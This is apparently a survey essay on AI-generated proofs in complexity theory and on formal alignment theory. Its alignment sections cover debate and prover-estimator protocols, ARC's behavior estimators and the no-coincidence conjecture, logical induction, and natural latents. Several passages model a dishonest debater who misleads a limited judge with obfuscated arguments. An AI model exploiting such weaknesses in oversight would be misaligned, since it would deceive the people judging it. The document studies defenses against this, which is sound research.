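The August bound added a factor of log log n to the trivial bound, while this one would exceed every polynomial. It would also answer the question that Robert said was stuck at n². If the permanent were the determinant of a matrix of polynomial size, Gaussian elimination would make it easy to compute, so a proof that the permanent is hard shows that the matrix must be larger than any polynomial in n.

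Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a human contribution to the mathematics. Anthropic lists Claude as the only author and says that an internal research model discovered the result. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*, OpenAI attributes the manuscripts in its collection to an internal model and warns that they are raw research results that may contain problems.

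Both papers have Lean proofs, and Anthropic's has had more checking by machine. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's proof passed an external check with three independently written verifiers, so a bug in a single kernel is an unlikely source of error. The verifiers cannot determine whether the formal statement expresses Valiant's conjecture. That should be easier for a reader to confirm than the equivalent for ETH, because the statement does not involve machines or running times. Anthropic's documentation states that "no human mathematician has checked the proof." As of late November 2026, nobody had published an independent expert review of either paper, so VP ≠ VNP is also still a claim.

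Even a confirmed proof would not show that P and NP differ. An arithmetic circuit has to produce the permanent as a formula in its variables, while an ordinary program can also use the digits of the numbers it receives. The known implication goes the other way. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) cites a theorem by Bürgisser about versions of VP and VNP whose circuits may use only the constants 1 and −1. If these two classes were equal, every problem in NP would have Boolean circuits of polynomial size. Proving that some problem in NP has no such circuits would therefore also separate the algebraic classes, so theorists saw the algebraic question as the natural one to settle first.

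The paper's own theorem shows how far the field was from a direct proof. It states that either these restricted versions of VP and VNP differ, or some problem whose solutions one can check in exponential time needs logical circuits of nearly the largest possible size, or both are true. If Anthropic or OpenAI is right, the first statement is true, and the theorem no longer gives information about the second.

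### A claim about the Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform splits a signal of N samples into its frequencies. The standard algorithm since the 1960s, the fast Fourier transform, needs on the order of N log N operations. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts reduced the power of log N to just under 1. Another preprint of 24 November claims that about N√(log N) operations are both sufficient and necessary. For a million samples, √(log N) is about 4.5 and log N is about 20, but this comparison leaves out constants that could outweigh the difference.

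The claim applies to linear circuits, which can only add inputs and multiply them by constants. Root.cz reports that Lean proofs cover the main statements, though as of late November this was also a claim.

### How theorists reacted in November

Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes reading these preprints on his phone at a dinner with colleagues as the companies uploaded them. The proof of a lower bound on ω surprised him more than the value of ω did. Colleagues had often told him with great confidence that ω was 2, and he had doubted it only because he saw no strong argument for it. He had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, and he now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far."

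Aaronson also mentions a preprint by Yupan Liu on quantum interactive proofs, a generalization of QMA in which the prover and the verifier exchange several messages. Liu proved, with help from AI, that two messages are as powerful as any polynomial number. Aaronson thinks this would have been one of the year's top results in complexity theory as recently as 2025, but in November 2026 he had to remind himself that it had happened.

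Aaronson assumes that any proof published directly by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is evidence against it. He has little patience for critics who point to small differences between a Lean proof and the written one, though he expects that understanding the proofs may take years. The October withdrawals partly support him, since none of the three manuscripts had a Lean proof. His rule is sensible for deciding what to read or work on next, but anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the written argument still has to check it, as with Ky and Tran's proof.

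Others are less sure that these results bring P ≠ NP closer. A post of 8 November on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) admits underestimating how soon AI would find proofs by itself, but still predicts that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not come up with alone. The post predates both the VP ≠ VNP papers and the lower bound on ω. РБК-Україна reports that Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford thinks the VP ≠ VNP papers could bring researchers closer to settling P versus NP, but that this would probably take new approaches. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented and said theorists need time to study the proofs and find where else the methods apply.

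## What formal alignment theory tries to prove

Formal alignment theory tries to prove theorems about when an AI system can be trusted, overseen or predicted. It takes most of its methods from the fields covered so far. Complexity theory offers ways for a weak judge to check a powerful computer, and learning theory offers guarantees for a learner in an unknown environment. Every theorem below represents people, neural networks or the world as a mathematical object, so it applies to a real system only if that representation is accurate.

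### Debate before a limited judge

People can train an AI system with feedback only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. When answers are too hard to judge directly, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two systems to argue against each other in front of a human. Its theorem replaces the human with a polynomial-time algorithm and gives the debaters unlimited computing power.

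Their result concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer. The proof uses a standard fact, that every problem in PSPACE translates into formulas whose variables are introduced alternately by "there is" and "for every". A small example is

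there is an x such that for every y there is a z with (x or y) and (not y or z) and (y or not z).

Alice argues that this is true and Bob that it is false. Alice picks x, Bob picks y, Alice picks z, and the judge checks the three clauses. Alice has to make x true, because otherwise Bob makes y false and the first clause fails. The other two clauses hold exactly when z equals y, so she copies Bob's choice and wins. If she had to pick z before Bob picked y, he would pick the opposite value and win, so the formula with z and y in that order is false. Under optimal play, the debater who is right wins. The judge only has to see one debate, even though a formula with 100 variables allows 2^100 of them.

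*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. For an input of length n, a number of queries to the transcript proportional to log n is enough. For a million bits, that is on the order of 20 queries.

However, the 2018 theorem does not limit how much computation the debaters need. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, of which 15 are below 50 and 11 are above. Bob points to the upper half, which contains only 10. Alice then has to split her claim about that half, and after at most seven rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. But Bob has to know the correct count for every range. The best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes among numbers of up to n bits takes roughly 2^(n/2) time.

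"AI Safety via Debate" describes its complexity results as "analogies only". Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question about people and tasks. Its one experiment used an image classifier as the judge. When the classifier could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Debaters with limited time

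*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that honest debaters can win in polynomial time. It also models human judgment as an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions. The debaters may consult the oracle freely because they are assumed to have learned to predict people's answers. When the verifier consults it, a real person has to answer.

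In their definition, a debate protocol has three costs: the running time of the honest debaters, the running time of the verifier, and the number of oracle queries the verifier makes. The protocol decides a problem if it meets two conditions for some fixed probabilities c above 1/2 and s below 1/2:

- **Completeness:** if the answer is yes, the honest Alice convinces the verifier with probability at least c, even if Bob has unlimited computing power.
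- **Soundness:** if the answer is no, no Alice can convince the verifier with probability above s when Bob is honest, even if she has unlimited computing power.

Suppose a machine solves a problem in T steps, some of which are oracle queries of length l. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a protocol in which the honest debaters need time O(T log T), the verifier needs time O(l log T), and the number of human judgments is constant. Alice writes out all T steps, Bob names one he considers wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. The verifier can question separate copies of Alice that do not communicate, so she cannot adapt her transcript after learning which step Bob chose.

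Competition between the debaters matters here. A single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer to a PSPACE problem, but the same is not true of some computations that consult an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops efficient single-prover protocols for computations with an oracle.

Human answers vary, so the 2023 paper also allows a random oracle. Small errors in its probabilities could add up over T steps. To rule this out, the theorem assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that changing every oracle probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by at most about Kε. The number of human judgments then grows with K² and not with T, but it can still be impractically large. With the constants in the printed protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million judgments of one disputed step. A Lean proof covers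 this theorem, with somewhat different constants.

The Lean proof does not cover the assumptions about people. The model requires that a person with enough time could check every step of the argument, and that the debaters can predict human answers accurately. The oracle's answers also count as true by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where people are wrong about some of the questions.

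### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out a complete argument takes a lot of work. Alice could do less work by breaking a claim into parts and defending only the part that Bob disputes, as in the prime-counting debate. But this allows obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can locate.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a composite number is prime. She divides the possible divisors into ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. If the number is 8,633, Bob can search the ranges and find 89. If it is the product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each, he can't find a divisor, because nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers. Both debaters can use a fast primality test to learn that one of the ranges contains a divisor, but Bob has to name the range, so he is likely to lose even though he is right.

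Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Bob express uncertainty instead. Alice becomes the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the original claim is true.
2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice named, she earns a reward in proportion to the error. If they imply the opposite, she loses that amount.
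4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it. After d rounds, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's estimates.

In the prime-number example with ten ranges, Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing the smaller divisor. Alice can only guess which one does. She will probably pick a range without it, where Bob's estimate is wrong by only 0.1. After another split into ten, his estimate is wrong by only 0.01. Her rewards are therefore small.

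### The stability assumption

Bob could use the same method against an honest Alice. Suppose a true claim requires all ten of its subclaims. Bob says exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be false. His probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.1, but his estimates imply that the whole claim is certainly false.

The theorem therefore assumes stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable at a claim if, for every ε above zero, any probability distribution that gives each subclaim the wrong answer with probability at most ε gives the claim the wrong answer with probability at most ρε. For the claim with ten necessary parts, the smallest possible ρ is 10. Claims that rest on overlapping evidence have a smaller ρ. If six of nine studies support a drug, at least two of the six must be wrong to change the majority. If each study is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected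 number of wrong studies among the six is at most 6ε, so the majority changes with probability at most 3ε, and ρ is 3.

The smallest ρ equals a standard quantity called fractional block sensitivity. By linear programming duality, it also equals the smallest total weight of a fractional certificate, which is central to the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. For the nine studies, putting a weight of 1/2 on each of the six favorable ones gives a fractional certificate of total weight 3.

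The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** suppose Alice can answer the original question and every subclaim correctly on all but a fraction γ of the inputs, and her decomposition is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then she has a strategy that earns an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on all but a fraction 2γ of the inputs, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy of Alice and every η above zero, some Bob keeps her average reward to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the probability that her original answer is right. For inputs of length n, this Bob is a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) that may consult Alice's strategy.

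An Alice who is always right can thus earn about 1/ρ^(d+1), while one who is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.8/ρ^(d+1) + η. Soundness does not require stability, so an unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose but cannot help a dishonest one win. Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. With five rounds and ten subclaims per round, challenging subclaims at random would find a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With stability and ρ = 3, a useful training signal takes on the order of 3⁵ = 243 debates.

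The proof of soundness uses gradient descent, the method from the step-size problem. It starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely. As long as some simple test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his estimates from the truth, a gradient step adjusts them to reduce the difference. A standard convergence theorem limits the number of steps, however hard the subclaims are. The procedure shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and nobody could run it in practice because each step uses the true answers. Bob's size also grows quickly with the number of subclaims, q, since the factor 2^(3q) is about a billion when q is ten.

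The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong. It defined stability through conditional probabilities of the subclaims instead of the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and are co-authors of the version dated 23 July 2026.

Applying the theorem to a real system requires assuming that training finds an equilibrium in which Bob responds almost optimally to Alice, and that the final human judgment is right. Useful arguments must also have stable decompositions. Mathematical proofs often lack these because a single false step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

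### Estimating behavior without sampling

Debate still relies on a person to judge the final subclaim. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead wants to use a neural network's weights to calculate how often it will behave in a given way. Testing may miss behavior that is very rare or appears only in situations the testers cannot create.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. Its central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. As one of its researchers describes it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the principle is that for any type of network and any precision, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. "Mechanistic" has no exact definition, but the working rule is never to assume that unseen cases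 resemble the ones already seen.

His example concerns the numbers up to 2^30. Give each number a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose that 530 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers score +1, so the 1,000 scores sum to 60. Sampling gives an estimate of 60/1,000 = 0.06. A mechanistic estimator assumes that the scores are unrelated and average zero. Under that assumption, the 1,000 known scores provide no information about the others, so its estimate is 60/2^30, or about 0.00000006. This estimate can be badly wrong if the assumption is false. ARC holds that any such failure has an explanation that one could give the estimator as advice.

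For neural networks, a simple example is a single neuron that outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The average of 100 random samples would typically miss this by about 0.06. An algorithm from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) extends such calculations to many layers by tracking the mean, the variance and related higher-order quantities from each layer to the next. According to ARC, the algorithm needs less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, averaged over networks with random weights. ARC has also started a public contest to improve it.

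Training gives a network's weights structure that random weights lack, so the estimator would need a description of this structure as advice. *Competing with sampling* allows the description to be as large as the network and as hard for people to understand, since only an algorithm has to read it.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The plan assumes that such descriptions exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar informal principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are built from gates that never give two different inputs the same output.

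Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V that receives C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

- For every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

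Property P is a suitable coincidence because a random circuit is extremely unlikely to have it. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all possible strings, each of these inputs has a 1/1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such outputs is about 1,024, and the probability of none is about e^(−1,024), or 10^(−445). Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and a short π could encode this reason.

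In an earlier version of the conjecture, the coincidence was that an ordinary circuit outputs 1 on every input. This version was too easy, because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and would not need an explanation. Property P avoids this problem because, even when an input with the forbidden kind of output exists, it may be too rare to find by sampling.

The conjecture is a weaker form of the statement NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The class coNP contains the problems for which one can quickly check a proof that the answer is no. Deciding whether C has property P is at least as hard as every problem in coNP. The conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if V had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random circuits. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened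 version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

As of the 2026 overview, no one had proved or refuted the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center expects that the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having property P by pure chance. The group still hopes to find a specific V that probably works. If the conjecture turned out to be false for a meaningful reason, the group might change its research direction.

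A proof would still leave much to do for neural networks, because the conjecture is about reversible circuits and asserts that a π exists without giving a way to find one. Finding it could be very hard. Most cryptographers believe that anyone can rewrite a program so that no efficient observer learns more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's structure were hidden in this way, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it appears during training. According to the overview, the group does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

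### Beliefs about unproved statements

ARC's estimators make informed guesses about mathematical facts they have not computed. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such guesses, because it assigns every theorem a probability of 1 from the start. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for good guesses in *Logical Induction* (2016). A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents this standard as a partial solution to the problem.

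The standard uses an imaginary market that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if false, so the price acts as a probability. A deductive process is a computable sequence of growing, finite sets of sentences, such as the theorems a proof-search program has found by each day.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares based on the prices. On a given day, its holdings have one possible value for each way of making sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems found so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, meaning that it risks a limited amount and can gain an unlimited one. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. The main theorem is that, for every deductive process,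 some computable market meets this criterion.

Suppose the market kept pricing statements of the form "this distant digit of π is even" at 0.70, although only about half of them were true. A trader could sell one share, wait until the process settled the statement, and then sell another. The trader would gain 0.70 about half the time and lose 0.30 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.20 per share. The trader could repeat this without end, so a market that meets the criterion must learn to price such statements close to 0.5 before it can compute the digits.

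The existence proof relies on prices that leave traders nothing to gain. A trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. With one trader and one sentence, the market sets the price at 1 if the trader would still buy there, since a buyer cannot profit at that price. If the trader would still sell at 0, the market sets the price at 0. Otherwise, the trader does not trade at some price in between, and the market uses that price. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences. To handle many traders, the market combines all the efficient ones into a single trader, with limits on their budgets.

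The theorem does not provide a practical method. The market is computable but extremely slow, and the criterion concerns only the long run, so it does not limit how long prices can take to become good. Applying the theorem to an AI system also requires assuming that the system's beliefs at least approximately meet the criterion, and no theorem shows that training a neural network produces such beliefs.

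### Regret in an environment that is only partly known

In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy aims to describe AI agents through the kind of guarantees that learning theorists prove. Such guarantees usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. The world is far more complicated than any agent's hypotheses, so Kosoy allows a hypothesis to leave part of the environment unspecified.

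*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025) does this for a simple kind of repeated choice. In each round, an agent picks one of several options, called arms, and observes an outcome that determines its reward. A hypothesis assigns each arm a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes. The true hypothesis is fixed but unknown to the agent, and in each round an opponent may choose any distribution from the set that hypothesis assigns to the chosen arm.

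The value V of the true hypothesis is the best expected reward that the agent could guarantee if it knew the hypothesis:

V = the maximum over arms of the minimum expected reward over the distributions allowed for that arm.

The regret after N rounds is N·V minus the agent's expected total reward. For example, suppose the opponent can set one arm's probability of winning anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, and another arm's is fixed at 0.5. The first arm guarantees only 0.3, so V is 0.5.

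For hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, Kosoy's IUCB algorithm has regret of order √N against every opponent, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constant depends on the dimension and shape of the hypothesis class. If the bound were exactly √N, the agent in the example would win at least 4,900 of 10,000 rounds on average, while an agent that knew the hypothesis would be guaranteed an average of 5,000. The average regret per round goes to zero as N grows.

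The algorithm uses optimism, a standard idea in learning theory. The agent picks a hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward among those that still fit the data, and plays the best arm under that hypothesis. If the outcomes stay consistent with the hypothesis, the agent earns about as much as the hypothesis guarantees, which is at least V; otherwise, the agent can rule it out. The agent therefore never has to learn the opponent's behavior exactly.

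*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the same approach to agents whose actions affect later situations. In a bandit problem, a bad choice loses only one round's reward, so the agent can try every arm without lasting harm. But an AI system in the world may take an irreversible action, which the regret bound does not cover.

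The bound also assumes that the reward measures what people want and that the true hypothesis is in the agent's class. Sets of distributions make the second assumption easier to satisfy but do not remove it. Regret counts rounds, not computing time, so an algorithm with low regret could still be too slow to run. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses computing time.

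## Whether progress here predicts progress in alignment theory

Models have contributed far less to alignment theory than to the fields it borrows from. The clearest contribution as of early December 2026 is a theorem about natural latents that two researchers stated in 2025 but failed to prove.

### A theorem about natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell study natural latents as part of a research program on the concepts that different minds would share. *The Plan* (2025), an update on this program, proposes to sort out "our fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction" and then look among an AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target.

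Roughly, a natural latent is a quantity that accounts for what two sets of observations have in common and that can be estimated from either set alone. Suppose X and Y are each 500 rolls of the same biased die. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about Y from X. Either set of rolls also gives nearly as good an estimate of the bias as both together. The bias is a stochastic natural latent, because the rolls leave its later decimal places uncertain. A deterministic natural latent must be almost certain given X alone, and also given Y alone. One way to look for such a latent is to round the bias to few enough decimal places that either set of rolls almost determines the rounded value, but enough that the value still explains why X and Y are related.

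In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one that is about as good also exists. One reader of the *$500 Bounty Problem* gave Gemini their plan for a proof, but Gemini could not complete the proof. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* and wrote that they expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents". Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step that nobody could repair.

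Lorell announced a new proof on 11 August 2026 in *Redux*, after about a month of experiments in which frontier models wrote formal statements and proofs in Lean. The theorem compares two sums of errors, measured in bits. I(X;Y|V) is the information that X still provides about Y once V is known, and H(Γ|X) is the uncertainty about Γ that remains after seeing X. The theorem states that there is a constant C such that, for all X and Y with finitely many values, some function Γ of X and Y satisfies

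I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · (I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X))

for every latent V. The left side is the total error of a deterministic latent, and the bracket on the right is the total error of a stochastic one. The first proof gave C = 1771.

Lorell did not write the proof out in prose, calling it "not suitable for even impolite human company", and he had not studied its internals closely. The theorem is still well established. Before the post appeared, a reader had formalized the same conjecture without AI. This reader wrote a small amount of code to connect Lorell's proof to their own statement, then ran the result through the comparator tool described earlier. Neither company's ETH proof came with this kind of check.

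Readers then lowered the constant C, mostly with the help of models, to 698, 517, 96 and finally below 7. The last bound has a Lean proof. Another calculation, which uses exact arithmetic but not Lean, indicates that C must be above 2. That result was still a claim as of autumn 2026.

The size of the constant matters because the bounty asked for a latent whose errors were "roughly" as small as the original ones, and Wentworth and Lorell had said that two or three times the original error would be fine. If each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, the theorem guarantees deterministic errors of at most 3Cε. This bound is 5,313ε for the first proof and 21ε for C = 7. Lorell also wants a nearly exact constant because he expects its proof to explain more. If the true value is 2, he thinks a proof that gives 500 probably depends on steps that have little to do with why the theorem holds.

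### What the models could not decide

The discussion under Lorell's post shows where people were still needed. One reader disliked adding the errors together. They wanted a theorem that required I(X;Y|Γ) to be no larger than I(X;Y|V) and compared only the other two errors. Claude Opus 5 refuted this version with a small example, which another reader posted.

Let X be a fair coin toss, and let Y agree with X 90% of the time. The latent V reveals X with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. Its last two errors add up to about 0.0047 bits. V removes a little of the dependence between X and Y, and Γ has to remove at least as much, so Γ can't be constant. Every non-constant function of X and Y has errors of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times as large. If V reveals X with probability 0.1%, the ratio is a thousand, so no fixed constant factor can work. The reader agreed and began looking at a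 weaker version.

A model can therefore help people choose a statement by quickly ruling out false ones, but choosing among the true ones is harder. A reader who extended the theorem to any number of observables, mainly with GPT-5.6, reported a Lean proof and was happy with the formal definitions. They later noticed that the proof covered only latents recoverable from all the observables except one, when they had meant latents recoverable from any single observable, a stronger requirement. The Lean proof was valid throughout, and the reader soon added the intended version.

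Not every attempt succeeded. One reader spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable to prove the conjecture and another week on a formalization, but gave up after the model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times. The theorem's importance is also disputed. A reader who used many tokens to improve it does not think it is "particularly important for the broader natural abstractions agenda". In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had expected it to be much more important.

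### Searches for other results

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes a list of open problems about debate. One web search for AI-written solutions to them found none, and another found no AI-written proof or refutation of the Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture. Neither search covered the laboratories' long lists of released manuscripts, so they may have missed some results.

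OpenAI's August batch was unlikely to include problems from alignment theory because, as Willison notes, the company chose problems that had been stuck for at least a decade. The debate model dates from 2018 and the no-coincidence conjecture from 2025, so neither could have produced a problem old enough to qualify. The absence of alignment problems from the batch is therefore weak evidence of how hard they are for a model.

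Models contribute to alignment theory in ways that do not produce a major theorem. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that its researchers use AI extensively in their technical work. He is hiring someone to automate as much of that work as possible. ARC also has a public contest in which contestants receive the weights of a random neural network and must predict the average output of each neuron within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* explicitly permits contestants to develop their methods with language models, and a leaderboard ranks the methods by performance. ARC promises at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

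### Why the successes might carry over

The argument for expecting more predates most of the results. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, an essay from around the beginning of 2025, noted that theoretical work on alignment had become less common as people came to expect advanced AI sooner. It predicted that formal mathematics would progress unusually fast because a proof checker can grade every attempt, which provides a "beautifully clean training signal". It argued that alignment theory might therefore still produce useful results before advanced AI arrives. Its prediction about mathematics has held up well.

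Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the first debate paper, and the mathematician Daniel Murfet are now building a nonprofit, Resolution, on a similar idea. It hopes to raise $100–150 million at first and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders write that "theory unlocks higher automation" and that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They reason that automated research produces a lot of false progress, and that people can supervise more of it if they filter it with both proofs and experiments, which can eliminate different bad ideas.

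Alignment theory also shares tools with the fields where models have done well. The fractional certificates in the Aaronson–Ambainis proof measure the stability of an argument in debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* relates the number of transcript bits a judge must read to circuit size, so a strong enough lower bound on the number of bits would give a new lower bound on circuit size. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) starts from the interactive proofs of complexity theory and lets the verifier return the prover to an earlier state and ask a different question, which is possible because the prover is an AI model that the verifier runs.

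Some people work on both theoretical computer science and alignment theory. Lijie Chen, for example, worked on OpenAI's August announcement and on the corrected theorem on prover-estimator debate. UK AISI funds research in complexity theory, game theory and learning theory for use in alignment. Resolution's founders say ARC's kind of research has been producing conjectures in complexity theory, which researchers elsewhere in that field may be able to settle. A model would not need any knowledge of alignment to settle such a conjecture.

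### Why they might not

Resolution's founders also give the main reason for doubt, which is that research requires judgment about which theorems to prove. They suggest that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions". Researchers learn this judgment through long experience, and the founders say current models have less of it than the best people do. They also warn that mistakes in work guided by it can be very hard to catch.

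Others who work on alignment make a similar distinction between technical and conceptual work. Christiano expects models to take over more of ARC's technical work, but fears that their conceptual research may remain "slop" optimized for short-term performance. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* describes AI systems as "bad at messy conceptual reasoning" and unreliable where there is no ground truth. A research stream at MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, warns that an excellent mathematician without philosophical skill might struggle to tell "what assumptions and theorems are useful/interesting". Models that prove theorems well could have the same weakness.

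Recent work on debate suggests that much depends on definitions. The 2018 theorem shows that the honest debater has a winning strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that a strategy can exist without training finding it, and calls for a theory centered on learning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can be honest, follow all the rules and still use the transcript to disclose information they should not. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) returns to a stronger notion of equilibrium than the one in prover-estimator debate, and designs a protocol to achieve it.

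A Lean proof of the 2018 theorem would not have exposed any of these problems, because the theorem is true. Somebody had to compare the theorem with the situation it was meant to describe and notice what was missing. Claude's refutation of the natural-latents variant was a different kind of task, because that statement was mathematically false. No program can verify, as Lean verifies a proof, whether a definition of honesty captures what people need from a trustworthy system.

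Alignment theory is also a small field. Resolution's founders write that it has no large organization devoted to theory. It has no counterpart to the 800 papers built on ETH, and few open problems that everyone agrees are important. In October, OpenAI gave one model a long list of problems and published whatever it solved. That approach suits a field with thousands of well-posed questions. If progress depends on five questions, a success rate like OpenAI's 9% will probably leave all five open.

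The shortage of alignment literature may matter less than the shortage of questions. Models do best on problems that resemble published ones, but those need not be about alignment. Once Wentworth and Lorell had expressed their natural-latents question in terms of entropy, a model could draw on published work on entropy. According to Claude's description, the proof that lowered the natural-latents constant to 698 used maximal correlation and Hölder's inequality, which are standard tools in probability and analysis.

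### Sorting the open problems

Three features separate the problems on which models have succeeded from much of alignment theory:

- **The statement was fixed beforehand.** Barzilai and Shamir's step-size question, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and the bounty all existed before anyone gave them to a model.
- **Someone could check success at a reasonable cost.** A scoring program, a Lean kernel or a specialist could judge the answer without having to find it.
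- **The model did not choose the question.** The exceptions are small, such as the result on complete monotonicity that GPT-5.2 Pro added without being asked.

The natural-latents theorem has all three features, apart from some freedom in the constant and the form of the errors. It is only one case, but it fits the analogy. The table compares other problems in alignment theory on the same features. The last column is a judgment about the main obstacle to progress on each problem.

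| Problem | Is the statement fixed? | Is success cheap to check? | Must the solver choose the question? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating outputs of random networks | Yes | Yes, by a score | No | Labor |
| Improving the bounds for prover-estimator debate | Yes | Yes, by a proof | No | Labor |
| Adding counterarguments to prover-estimator debate | Partly | Only after someone defines the protocol | Partly | Both |
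| No-coincidence conjecture | Yes | No | No | Concepts |
| Describing structure in trained networks | No | No | Yes | Concepts |
| Detecting good results with bad causes | No | No | Yes | Concepts |
| Defining what to align a system to | No | No | Yes | Concepts |

Recent progress is most likely to carry over to the first two rows. The Alignment Research Center calls its work on estimators "extremely parallelizable", because one person can extend a method to transformers while another studies a different kind of computation. UK AISI asks whether one can remove a factor from a bound on debate or prove that the bound is already tight. These tasks resemble the improvements to the step-size bound and the natural-latents constant.

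Success with random networks would still leave most of ARC's problem unsolved. AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard", and reports that ARC's existing methods break down as networks get deeper. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case in a proof by induction, and describes the inductive step as probably much harder.

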